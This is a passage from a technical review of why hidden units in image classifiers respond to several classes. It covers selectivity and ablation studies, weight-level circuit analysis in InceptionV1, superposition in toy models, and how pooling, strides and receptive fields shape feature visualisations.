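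That last figure is weaker evidence against calling the unit a monarch detector than it seems. Monarchs make up fewer than 2 in every 1,000 of the photographs, so a threshold that wrongly admits a tenth of the other images admits about 72,000 of them. Any detector for a rare class has this problem, and a hidden unit doesn't have to classify images by itself. The photographs with no response are stronger evidence. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

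Newer networks gave similar results. The researchers looked at units that Network Dissection, a method that compares a unit's responses with labelled regions of images, had classed as bus detectors. One was unit 494 in block 4e of InceptionV1. Its mean activation was 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for other images, but none of its 100 most activating images showed a bus. Feature visualisation pushes a unit towards the top of its range, so the optimised picture for this unit could show something other than a bus, even though its activation is higher on average for buses.

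### What people saw in the optimised pictures

In the same paper, Gale and colleagues tested the optimised pictures themselves. They made 100 pictures per unit, using a learned prior to keep them realistic, and showed them together in a ten-by-ten panel. Five or six people said whether the pictures in each panel had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it.

| Layer | Units | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of those, name matched the class of the most activating photograph |
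|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| fc8 (class units) | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

People could usually name what a class unit's pictures showed, and the name was nearly always right. For hidden units, they rarely agreed that there was anything to name. When they did agree, the name usually differed from the class of the most activating photograph. In conv5, where they agreed on only 11 of the 256 units (4.3%), the name never matched the class with the highest selectivity index. For unit 183 in conv5, people said "dogs" and the most activating photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor".

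A panel that mixed dogs with cars might get a "no", but so would an unrecognisable pattern or a clear picture of fur, because the instructions told people not to count a shared colour, shape or texture. The low figures for conv5 and fc6 therefore don't measure how many units give blended pictures, since they reflect units that respond to one visual property as well as units that respond to a jumble. They show that recognisable objects, like the turtle and scuba diver in fc6, are not typical of hidden units, at least with this method.

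### Whether selective units matter

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks need units that are selective for a class by fixing units' outputs at zero and measuring how much this damaged performance. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.095). In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that effect came from the early layers. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than others. The researchers warned that activation maximisation "may be misleading" as a way of understanding networks. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels.

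Removing a single hidden unit can sharply reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet and measured the effect on each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in that network's conv5 layer, removal reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. The largest drop among 365 classes will always be partly due to chance, so the researchers also removed random mixtures of units for comparison, and this did less damage to particular classes. Removing more selective units also tended to cause a larger drop in the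 worst-affected class.

Removing a hidden unit can hurt recognition of classes that look unrelated until one sees the images that activate the unit. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, one unit responded to trade signs on a white background. Removing it hurt recognition of "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle", which have little in common except lettering on a pale surface. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

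Ablation is limited because the network has already learned to rely on the unit being removed. If several units do the same job, removing one may have little effect even when the job is essential. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided both problems by controlling selectivity during training. They added a term to the training objective that penalised a high average selectivity index in the hidden layers, and could reverse its sign to reward selectivity instead.

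An 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, reached 51.6% accuracy with an average selectivity index of 0.35 when trained normally. A moderate penalty on selectivity lowered the index to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered the index to 0.12, and the network was still not significantly worse than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer ResNet lost only about 2% of accuracy when its average index was close to zero. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

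The penalty might only have moved class-specific information from single units into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. Its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, although less so in the last two convolutional layers. Image classifiers can therefore work well with hidden units that respond to many classes. Those classes may still be related, since a unit that responds to fur or wheels would also have a lower selectivity index than a unit that responds to one breed or one model of car.

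In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked class selectivity as a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first few passes through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last ones. Removing the most selective channels did less harm than removing random channels in the early and middle layers, but more in the last layers. Penalising selectivity from the start impaired training, but starting the penalty after five passes had little effect.

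This early rise in class selectivity may still be consistent with the finding that AlexNet learned broad groups first. A unit that responds equally to 100 breeds of dog can have an index of 0.78, so units could be specific to groups early in training and still score highly, though neither paper tests this.

No one seems to have repeated Gale and colleagues' comparison on a current vision transformer. The nearest recent evidence is from Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), who studied vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They ran the same images through pairs of separately trained models and looked for units with closely matching responses. The number of matched units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units would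 have about four times as many matches, so the matched share shrinks. Matched units became more selective in larger models, while the growing majority of unmatched units remained less selective. The study used a different measure from the class selectivity index, and its transformers differ a good deal from AlexNet, but the result gives no reason to expect a randomly chosen unit in a large model to respond to just one thing.

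### What class averages leave out

Class averages can show that poodles and terriers both activate a unit, but not which feature of the images activates it. Photographs of dogs contain fur, muzzles, ears, collars and often grass, and the label "poodle" doesn't distinguish between them. A unit that detects fur could have nearly the same average for every ImageNet class as a unit that combines separate detectors for different muzzles. Class averages therefore can't show whether a blended picture comes from a shared feature, like fur, or from a union of separate cases, like the muzzles.

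Averages also hide variation within a class. A mean response of 2 could come from photographs that all produce 2, or from a set in which half produce 0 and half produce 4. The monarch unit in fc6 responded to photographs of monarchs with values from 0 to 95 and a mean of 39. Alsallakh and colleagues found subgroups within single classes, such as red mushrooms among the mushrooms, that activated different sets of units.

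Changing the photographs gives more direct evidence about which visual properties matter. When Alsallakh and colleagues converted the validation images to greyscale, InceptionV1's accuracy fell by 60% on fruit but by only 3% on wheeled vehicles. Accuracy on tennis balls, which are nearly always the same colour in the training images, fell by 58%. Greyscale strawberries no longer activated the unit for red objects, and the network often misclassified them. The conversion left their outline and dots unchanged, so the unit's response must have depended on colour.

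## What the weights show about combined features

The weights leading into a unit can separate cases that class averages can't, because they show which earlier units raise its activation. Leaving aside position in the image, a hidden unit computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_i w_i a_i\Big)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the preceding layer, $w_i$ is the weight on it, and $b$ is the bias. Each product $w_i a_i$ is one earlier unit's contribution.

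Suppose unit P has a weight of 1 from a fur unit, while unit Q has weights of 1 from a poodle-muzzle unit and a terrier-muzzle unit. If the fur unit and the matching muzzle unit both respond at 3 to a photograph of either breed, P and Q also have activations of 3, so their class averages are identical. But P's activation comes from the fur unit for both breeds, while Q's comes from a different muzzle unit for each.

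In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read the weights of InceptionV1 this way, and they call a group of units and the weights between them a circuit. In a layer with 5-by-5 filters, the weights from one channel to another form a 5-by-5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. For a curve detector in block 3b, the positive weights from a simpler curve detector of the same orientation lie along a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The weights from simpler detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the curve. Each grid therefore shows where a response in the earlier channel raises or lowers the later unit's activation.

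Reading the weights has two weaknesses. Many layers of InceptionV1 apply a narrow set of 1-by-1 filters before the larger ones, and the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU between them. Researchers also can't interpret a weight from unit 212 until they know what that unit detects, which they learn partly from optimised pictures, so the weights are not a fully independent check on those pictures.

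### Dog heads facing left and right

A four-layer circuit in InceptionV1 handles dogs' heads seen from different sides. Three of those layers contain two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Units in each pathway have positive weights from earlier units for the same direction and negative weights from units for the opposite direction. Some of them detect a head with a neck, and their weights for the head are positive only on the correct side of the neck. At the end of the circuit, a unit with positive weights from both pathways responds to a dog's head facing either way.

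Olah and his co-authors call this pattern "unioning over cases", and it is the clearest example of the union described earlier as one possible cause of blended pictures. In a simplified version, let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one place in the image. The two pathways compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(l - r)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - l)$, and the last unit adds the results. With $l = 3$ and $r = 0$, or the reverse, the sum is 3. With $l = r = 3$, it is 0. The unit responds to either case but not both at once, so the researchers compare the circuit to the logical operation XOR.

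The optimised picture of the final unit nevertheless shows a head with impossible geometry. The weights suggest that this is because the regions where the unit accepts left-facing and right-facing heads extend in different directions from the centre, so the snouts meet at the same point. An image that joins parts of two heads around one snout could therefore satisfy both sets of weights. The inhibition between the pathways should count against such an image, but it is probably weaker than in the simplified version. The units for eyes, fur and snouts also have some direct connections to the later head units that bypass both pathways.

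Without the weights, the impossible head would look like evidence for a much simpler unit, one that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Such a unit would also respond to heads facing either way, because its response would not depend on where the parts are. Pooling is one source of this tolerance to position. The researchers were surprised that training had produced the more elaborate circuit. They planned to test their account by editing the weights, but *Zoom In* reports no such test.

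The two cases here are poses, not classes, and the circuit as described has no separate pathways for different breeds. A picture of the final unit could therefore combine a spaniel's ears with a terrier's muzzle even without a union over breeds. The ball unit, 5a:9, could be a union over kinds of ball, but *Zoom In* does not trace its inputs.

### Cars among the dog detectors

A second circuit starts with a unit in 4c that detects cars. Its weights from window detectors are positive in the upper part of its filter, and its weights from wheel detectors are positive in the lower part. Windows and wheels belong to the same object and have a fixed arrangement, so this unit is easy to describe.

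The next layer has no equally clean car unit. The 4c car unit has substantial weights to several units that mainly detect something else, in particular dogs. Those units respond to cars through this input and to dogs through their others, so an optimised picture of one of them could include parts of both dogs and cars.

In this circuit, a separate car detector comes before the layer that mixes cars with dogs, so the network can detect cars separately from dogs. Olah and his co-authors take this as evidence that the mixture is useful and call it superposition. Spreading cars over existing units leaves other units free, and later layers can still tell dogs from cars as long as the two seldom appear in the same place.

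The weights from the car unit to the dog units could instead be harmless leftovers that training did not remove because few photographs contain both cars and dogs. Ruling this out would require showing that later layers recover the car from the combined activity of these dog units, and that cutting the connections makes car recognition worse. *Zoom In* describes only the first step, in which the car signal spreads across the dog units.

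### Unit 4e:55 and the case for unrelated features

The standard example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things, is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In* uses the broader term "multifaceted" for any unit that responds to several distinct cases, related or not. The dog-head unit is multifaceted but not polysemantic, because the cases it responds to are related.

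Olah and colleagues considered whether 4e:55 might detect something that cats and cars have in common. They rejected the idea because optimisation produces cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If the unit detected one subtle property, the pictures should show that property rather than such complete and different objects.

This is a reasonable argument, but it relies on optimised pictures rather than the weights. AlexNet's picture of a turtle in goggles was just as detailed, yet a simple rounded outline could have caused it. Something similar could be true of 4e:55, since a cat's eyes and a car's headlights are both pairs of round, shiny spots.

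The furry legs have no pair of shiny spots like eyes or headlights, so a single property would have to cover all three while excluding most other things. Separate detectors are therefore the more likely explanation, though this isn't proven.

### A property without a name

The missing property could exist without people having a word for it, and the same article contains good evidence that this can happen. Early layers of InceptionV1 have units called high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of their receptive field has fine detail and the other side is smooth. This pattern often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers had not expected such a feature, and the units confused them at first. Someone who listed the objects in the top images without noticing the blur would probably have called these units polysemantic.

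The vertical rails shared by cradles, buses and fire escapes are a similar case from the ResNet trained on scenes. "Unrelated" may just mean that nobody has found the relation yet. *Zoom In* partly makes this true by definition, because it defines a meaningful feature as a response to an "articulable property" of the input, which excludes any property that nobody can put into words.

If someone proposes a specific property, new images can test it. Objects that have the property but are neither cats nor cars should activate 4e:55, as the spoon activated the fur unit. Cats and cars altered to remove the property should no longer activate 4e:55. If either prediction failed, that would count against the proposal, but the sceptic could always suggest another property.

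Researchers can use the weights to test whether the unit detects a single property or combines separate detectors, without having to guess the property. For each image that strongly activates the unit, they record how much each unit in the preceding layer contributed. If the unit detects a single property, cats and cars should activate it through largely the same inputs, and cutting those inputs should weaken the response to both. If it combines separate detectors, cutting the inputs that contribute to the cat response should remove that response and leave the response to cars almost unchanged. No one seems to have published this test for 4e:55, but researchers have run similar tests on units in other networks.

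### Sorting images by their inputs

Hesse and colleagues looked for channels in the last convolutional layer of a 50-layer ResNet that mattered to at least two classes. For each class, they averaged the contributions from the preceding layer. They compared the two lists of averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. For example, contributions of (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0) have a similarity of 0.99, as one might expect for two dog breeds that share a muzzle detector, while (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) have a similarity of 0.1.

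The researchers called a channel polysemantic for a pair of classes if the similarity was below 0.5. They chose this threshold by hand, after finding that nearly all the pairs below it were far apart in WordNet. Channel 1660, the one for digital clocks and cauliflowers, scored 0.47, just under the threshold.

They also rewired the network to split each polysemantic channel in two, removing from each new channel the connections that mainly served the other's class. On images they had not used for the split, the first new channel responded at 114% of the original activation for its own class and at −9% for the other. The second responded at 125% and −21%. A third channel corrected for the connections that both new channels had kept, so the network's output did not change. Optimised pictures of the two parts of channel 1660 mostly separated clocks from cauliflowers, though faint cauliflower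 patterns remained in the clock picture. This suggests that the blend in this channel came at least partly from separate inputs rather than one shared feature.

Class labels are a crude way to divide images, because one class can contain several visual cases. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) instead took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the second-to-last layer of three ResNets and grouped them by their contributions alone. One unit's images split into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipstick and wild boar. The method always returns the number of groups requested, usually two here, so finding two groups is not evidence that a unit has two meanings. The researchers therefore compared the images using CLIP, a separate network, and found that images within a group looked more alike than images from different groups.

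A third example from *PURE* suggests that weights alone cannot settle the argument with the sceptic. One unit responded to white spots, and its images split into spots on dark round objects and spots on birds' wings. The unit's inputs differed between the two groups, even though both groups contained white spots. Separate inputs can show that a unit combines several detectors, but someone still has to judge whether the things they detect are related.

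DUNE, a 2026 method from Bağcı and colleagues, determines the number of groups from the data. It then divides each incoming weight among several subunits, so that their activations add up exactly to that of the original unit. One unit in the vision transformer DINOv2 split into three groups, for dogs, violins and oceans, and another split into four. The average score for how similar a unit's top images are rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits. Units fed by several distinct sets of inputs therefore also occur outside the convolutional networks of the 2010s.

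### Three features in two units

Why would training put unrelated things in one unit? The most developed answer is superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an arrangement for storing three colours in two units, each as a pattern of activity across both. Here it is with a car, a dog and a clock instead of the colours:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
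| Car | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Clock | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three patterns are arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the feature's entry for that unit in the table, adds the two products and applies a ReLU. If only a car is present, the units have the values (1, 0), and the sums are 1 for the car and −0.5 each for the dog and the clock. The ReLU turns both negative sums into zero, so the layer detects only the car.

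When a car and a dog are both present, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87). The sums are then 0.5 for the car, 0.5 for the dog and −1 for the clock, so the car and the dog each appear at half strength. When all three are present, their patterns cancel to (0, 0) and none of them appears.

Superposition therefore works well only if the features are rare. If each of three features appears independently in 5% of images, about 14% of images contain at least one of them, but only 0.7% contain two or more. Superposition then causes problems in about one in twenty of the images that contain any of the features. If each feature appears in half of all images, that share rises to more than half.

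In this arrangement, an optimised picture of unit 1 would show only a car, because the dog and the clock lower its value. But turning all three arrows by 45 degrees, and using the new entries to read them, changes none of the sums. The car becomes (0.71, 0.71), the dog (−0.97, 0.26) and the clock (0.26, −0.97). Unit 1 now rises for cars and clocks, and unit 2 for cars and dogs, so both could produce blended pictures, even though the layer stores the same information as before. In networks like InceptionV1, the arrows can't be turned freely like this, because a ReLU on the hidden units themselves sets every negative value to zero.

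The rotation also shows that units can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two units can represent a car as (0.71, 0.71) and a dog as (−0.71, 0.71). The second unit responds to both, even though there are only two features for the two units. Hesse and colleagues mention this, along with superposition, as a possible cause of polysemantic channels.

### When superposition appears in toy models

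In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on features they had made up, so they knew what the true features were. Each feature was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the features into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct them, with larger penalties for errors on more important features.

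A network with two hidden units, trained on five features, stored only the two most important when the features were almost always active, but stored more than two when they were rare. When five equally important features were each active 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU at the output, the networks never stored more features than they had units. The change from separate storage to superposition was abrupt and depended on each feature's importance and rarity.

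The hidden units in these first networks had no ReLU, so their axes could turn freely, as in the example above. In a second version with a ReLU on the hidden units, the features lined up with individual units much more. Some units stored one feature and others stored several, sometimes in the same network. As the features became rarer, more units became polysemantic.

In a third version, which computed the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 hidden units, many units had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Such a unit's highest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features. This resembles the earlier finding that far more units look polysemantic when one counts their weaker activations. An optimised picture of the unit can still include the minor features.

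Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The toy networks mostly had to copy their inputs, whereas an image classifier has to discard most of what is in a photograph.

### Similar classes or unrelated ones?

In the same toy networks, the researchers varied which features occurred together. When only one feature in a set could be active at a time, the networks tended to make those features share units. Features that always appeared together got separate directions if there was room. With less room, they ended up side by side, and with even less, the networks merged them and stored only what they had in common. The researchers' example is a set of animal features (fur, ears and eyes) and a set of building features (corners, windows and doors).

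In an image classifier, the theory predicts that a unit is more likely to combine a dog's muzzle with a car window than with a dog's ear. The car signal in the dog units fits that prediction, as do the clocks and cauliflowers. In its original form, the theory therefore mainly explains blends of unrelated classes.

It is harder to tell whether superposition explains blends of dog breeds. The answer depends on whether one counts whole breeds as features or the parts they share. Whole breeds look like good candidates for superposition because most photographs show only one. But a photograph of a poodle also contains much of what a terrier detector would respond to, so detectors for the two breeds would often be active together. A unit for a shared part such as fur can explain a blend of breeds without superposition, and this is the simpler explanation unless the weights show separate inputs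 for each breed.

More recent work suggests that superposition is not limited to unrelated features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar small networks on lists of the words that occur together in passages of Wikipedia. The networks made use of the complicated correlations between these words. They often gave related words similar directions, so that one word's activity helped to reconstruct another, as "December" did for "Christmas". The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word present, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it.

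Related words clustered most when the network had few hidden units or when training penalised large weights. Prieto and colleagues tested text, not images. If image classifiers behave the same way, superposition could also produce units that combine similar breeds of dog, and a blend of related classes would no longer be evidence against superposition.

There is still little direct evidence of superposition in trained vision networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory and lists open questions about superposition in trained networks. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) claims to have found superposition in a model that handles both images and text, where one unit responded strongly to circles and squares but only weakly to a triangle. That result doesn't show that the layer stores more features than it has units, and circles and squares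 may share a visual property that triangles lack.

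## How pooling and architecture contribute

A unit's incoming weights determine which features raise its activation, and the network's design determines how much detail about those features reaches the unit. Pooling is the step that most obviously removes detail. In InceptionV1, recognisable parts of objects first appear in block 4a, directly after a pooling step, so pooling is a plausible cause of the blended pictures.

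### What pooling computes

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, write pooling and convolution in the same form, which makes the difference between them easy to see. For one window of positions, pooling computes

$$s_u = \Big(\sum_{i} |f_{i,u}|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and a convolutional layer computes

$$c_o = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i}\sum_{u} \theta_{i,u,o}\, f_{i,u}\Big)$$

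Here $f_{i,u}$ is the response of channel $u$ at position $i$, and $\theta_{i,u,o}$ is the weight from that response to output channel $o$. With $p = 1$, pooling sums the responses, which after a ReLU is the same as averaging them, apart from a constant factor. As $p$ grows, the result approaches the maximum response.

The sum in the pooling formula runs over positions only, while the sum in the convolution runs over positions and channels. Ordinary pooling therefore can't merge a dog detector with a ball detector if they are separate channels, but the next convolution can, because it adds up all the channels with learned weights. Some designs, such as the maxout networks of 2013, pool across channels, but AlexNet, VGG, InceptionV1 and ResNet do not.

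Pooling discards position. Suppose one channel responds to ears and another to snouts, and the ear responses at four neighbouring positions are [0, 3, 0, 1] while the snout responses are [2, 0, 0, 0]. Max pooling gives 3 for ears and 2 for snouts, so a unit that adds them has an activation of 5. If the ear responses become [1, 0, 0, 3] and the snout responses [0, 0, 2, 0], the activation is still 5. Average pooling gives 1 for ears and 0.5 for snouts, so the activation is 1.5 however the responses are arranged. The unit therefore responds equally to an ear above the snout and an ear below it.

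Pooling loses information about position only within each window. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi's list of layers, neighbouring responses in AlexNet's conv5 layer are 16 pixels apart, and the last pooling step takes the maximum over a three-by-three block of them. An ear can therefore move by up to 32 pixels, about a seventh of the image's width, without leaving the window. But each unit in fc6 has separate weights for the 36 windows of every channel, so its response can still depend on the ears being in a higher window than the snout. Similarly, several pooling steps into InceptionV1, the dog-head circuit distinguishes a head on the left of a neck from one on the right.

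Mahendran and Vedaldi also tried to recover whole photographs from a layer's responses, by optimising an image until its responses in that layer all matched the photograph's. Up to the last pooling layer, the recovered images kept details of the original photograph, though they became fuzzier with depth. Only the fully connected layers gave loose arrangements of similar parts. Images recovered from fc7 in the 16-layer VGG, using photographs of a monkey and a spoonbill, showed several copies of the animal or its parts at different places and sizes. The researchers concluded that the deepest layers respond equivalently to the original and to a number of scrambled parts.

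This suggests that pooling is not the main reason arrangement gets lost, since the worst scrambling appears after the last pooling step. However, the evidence concerns whole layers. Hundreds of channels together can preserve a position that no single pooled response preserves, and an image optimised for one unit only has to activate that unit strongly. Both examples also involve scrambled parts of one animal rather than a mixture of two classes.

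### Hybrids and patchworks

The following calculation illustrates when two classes should appear in one picture, but does not model any real unit. Let $D$ be the evidence for a dog's face at one position and $B$ the evidence for a ball, and suppose that neither can exceed 3, because an image can only look so much like a dog or a ball.

| What the optimisation maximises | Highest value | What reaches it |
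|---|---|---|
| $D + B$ at one position | 6 | A dog's face and a ball together |
| $\max(D, B)$ at one position | 3 | Either one, or both |
| $\max(D, B)$ summed over four positions | 12 | A dog's face or a ball at each position, in any mixture |

Visualising a unit that adds the two features, a dog's face and a ball, produces a hybrid image. The face alone raises the unit's activation only to 3, so gradient ascent keeps changing the image until the ball appears too. If there is pooling between the feature detectors and the unit, the ball can be almost anywhere near the face.

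A unit that takes the maximum should not produce a blend. Suppose the starting noise gives $D = 0.2$ for the dog's face and $B = 0.1$ for the ball. Only the larger value affects the maximum, so only the dog's face has a gradient. The ascent then produces a clean picture of a dog. Other starting images should produce a clean ball. Real hidden units often behave differently. For example, the turtle in goggles from AlexNet's fc6 layer appeared from many different starting images. That fits a unit that adds its evidence better than one that takes the maximum, although it would also fit a unit for which one kind of picture is easier to reach.

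Ordinary max pooling does not compute the maximum across two channels, which is the maximum needed here. A network has to build it from weights and ReLUs, for instance as $\max(D, B) = B + \mathrm{ReLU}(D - B)$. With $D = 3$ and $B = 1$, this gives $1 + 2 = 3$. This construction takes two layers, and a trained network would probably only approximate it.

Most published feature visualisations are made by maximising a channel's total response across all positions. Suppose there are four positions, and either a dog or a ball produces a response of 3 at each. All 16 possible arrangements then score 12, but only two show a single class. If the starting noise determined each position independently, with dogs and balls equally likely, on average 14 out of 16 pictures would contain both, even though the unit itself never combines dogs with balls.

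This exaggerates the problem because real positions are not separate. Neighbouring responses share most of their pixels, and a dog's face at one position will often raise the dog evidence at the next. *Feature Visualization I*, an undated article on a personal website and unrelated to the 2017 article of nearly the same name, describes optimising one channel of InceptionV3 on a growing set of positions, added one at a time from the top left to the bottom right. Rope-like shapes near the top left kept changing even when positions at the bottom right were added. The article calls the reason unclear, but overlapping receptive fields would be enough to explain it.

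Optimising a single position should remove a patchwork but not a hybrid. This test is imperfect because a unit deep in the network also adds up responses from many positions in the layer below. If the detector producing those responses is activated by either class, a patchwork can form inside one receptive field.

The type of pooling also affects which copies of a part gradient ascent strengthens. With ear responses of [0, 3, 0, 1], max pooling passes the gradient only to the second position, and one strong ear is enough to reach the highest value. Average pooling passes a quarter of the gradient to each position. One ear at 3 with zeros elsewhere gives an average of only 0.75, and four ears at 3 are needed to bring the average to 3. Networks with average pooling should therefore produce more repeated fragments, though the published comparisons of pooling methods don't test this prediction.

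### Room for more than one object

A single response can combine a dog and a ball only if both fit into its receptive field. Pooling enlarges that field, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes.

AlexNet shows how large the effect is. A response in conv5 has a receptive field 163 pixels wide. If one removes the two pooling layers that come before it and leaves the filters as they are, the formula given earlier for a chain of layers yields

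$$r = 11 + 4 \times 4 + 3 \times (2 \times 4) = 51$$

The first layer's filters are 11 pixels wide and have a stride of 4. The second layer's filters are 5 wide and add four steps of 4 pixels. The next three layers have filters 3 wide and add two of these steps each, which brings the total to 51 pixels. In a 224-pixel image, a 51-pixel patch might hold one ear and part of an eye, whereas a 163-pixel patch can hold a whole dog with a ball in front of it.

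The area that matters in practice is smaller than the theoretical receptive field. When Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered images from only the central responses of a layer, the recovered region was in some cases much smaller than that field. Strides and extra layers enlarge the receptive field too, as pooling does. Large receptive fields make hybrids possible without making them any more likely for a particular unit.

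### Checkerboards in the gradient

*Feature Visualization* traces the checkerboard patterns to pooling and strides. These patterns are unrelated to what the unit detects. For strides, one can work out the pattern by counting.

Take a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row. The first window covers pixels 1 to 3, the next covers pixels 3 to 5, and the one after that covers pixels 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each lie in two windows and the others in one. If every weight is 1 and every window has the same gradient, the gradients along the row are

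$$1,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 1$$

In two dimensions the counts multiply, so away from the edges some pixels get a gradient of 4, some 2 and some 1. Each ascent step changes some pixels four times as much as their diagonal neighbours, and after hundreds of steps a grid appears. Trained filters have unequal weights, which can weaken or strengthen the pattern. Each further layer with a stride can add a coarser grid.

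Max pooling causes a different irregularity. It sends a window's whole gradient to the position with the largest response, and that position can change from one step to the next.

InceptionV3's first layer has filters of this kind, three wide with a stride of two. *Feature Visualization I* reports that optimising at a single image size left a fine grid in a minority of this layer's pictures. Optimising at several sizes in turn avoided this. Mahendran and Vedaldi shifted the image randomly before each optimisation step, over a range of about a quarter of the layer's stride, and explain that this counteracts the heavy downsampling in the early layers. The shifts made the structures in their picture for AlexNet's "tree frog" unit larger and crisper.

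The grid is equally likely in a picture of a dog and one of a car, so it can't explain why parts of both appear in the same image. It matters indirectly because it is one reason optimised pictures need image priors, which influence what the pictures show.

### Networks without pooling

If pooling caused the blends, networks without it should not have them. Springenberg and colleagues built such networks in 2014, but they did so to find out which parts of a classifier are needed for good accuracy. They suggested three reasons why pooling might help: it makes responses less sensitive to small changes in the image, it lets later layers cover more of the image, and it keeps channels separate, which might make training easier. They suspected that only the larger coverage was essential, which a convolution with a stride of two also provides.

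For each of three small networks, they trained variants with and without pooling and with and without an extra convolution in the same place. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10 for the deepest of the three:

| | No extra convolution | Extra convolution |
|---|---|---|
| With max pooling | 9.74% | 9.31% |
| Without pooling | 10.19% | 9.08% |

Pooling is evidently not essential for classifying images well. Removing the pooling and increasing the stride of the layer before it made the network slightly worse, but replacing the pooling with a new convolution made it slightly better than the original. A larger network of this type, with 12 convolutional layers and about a sixth as many weights as AlexNet, misclassified 41.2% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with AlexNet's 40.7%.

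Replacing pooling with a new convolution also adds mixing between channels, as the researchers point out. If the pictures from this version contained more or fewer blends, the extra mixing could be the reason. The version with only a larger stride would be a cleaner comparison, since it amounts to keeping one response from each window and ignoring the rest. But the researchers made pictures only for the ImageNet network, which has the new convolutions.

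"Striving for Simplicity" used Zeiler and Fergus's method, which projects a unit's response back to the pixels, on a network without pooling. With max pooling, the method needs a real photograph to determine which position had the largest value in each window. Without pooling, it can run without a photograph. Run this way, it produced clear patterns for the first three layers and nothing recognisable for the higher ones. The paper's explanation is that higher units tolerate so much variation that "there is no single image" that activates each of them most.

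If that is right, units with several different preferred images also develop without pooling, which would mean that a network can learn to ignore position, and perhaps other differences, through its convolutions alone. But the researchers inferred this from the failure of a method and didn't test it by looking for the different images. They noted separately that the projection doesn't always work well without max pooling, which could partly explain the failure.

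"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" introduced guided backpropagation as an alternative for the higher layers. It computes an ordinary gradient from a real image, but at each ReLU it also discards negative gradients coming from the layer above. This gave sharp pictures of the sixth and ninth layers. Each picture started from one of the ten photograph patches that most activated the unit, so it shows the important parts of that patch and can't combine a dog from one photograph with a car from another. We therefore can't tell from these pictures whether removing pooling reduces blending.

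### Changing only the pooling

A more direct comparison comes from Stergiou, Poppe and Kalliatakis (2021), in *Refining activation downsampling with SoftPool*, who replaced max pooling with a smoother alternative. SoftPool takes a weighted average of the responses in each window, in which larger responses have exponentially larger weights:

$$\tilde{a} = \sum_i w_i a_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

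SoftPool gives 2.54 for the ear responses [0, 3, 0, 1], between the average of 1 and the maximum of 3, and 1.42 for the snout responses [2, 0, 0, 0]. Like max pooling, it handles each channel separately and gives the same result whatever the order of the responses, so it also discards their positions within the window. It keeps more information about the weaker responses than max pooling does, and they receive some gradient too.

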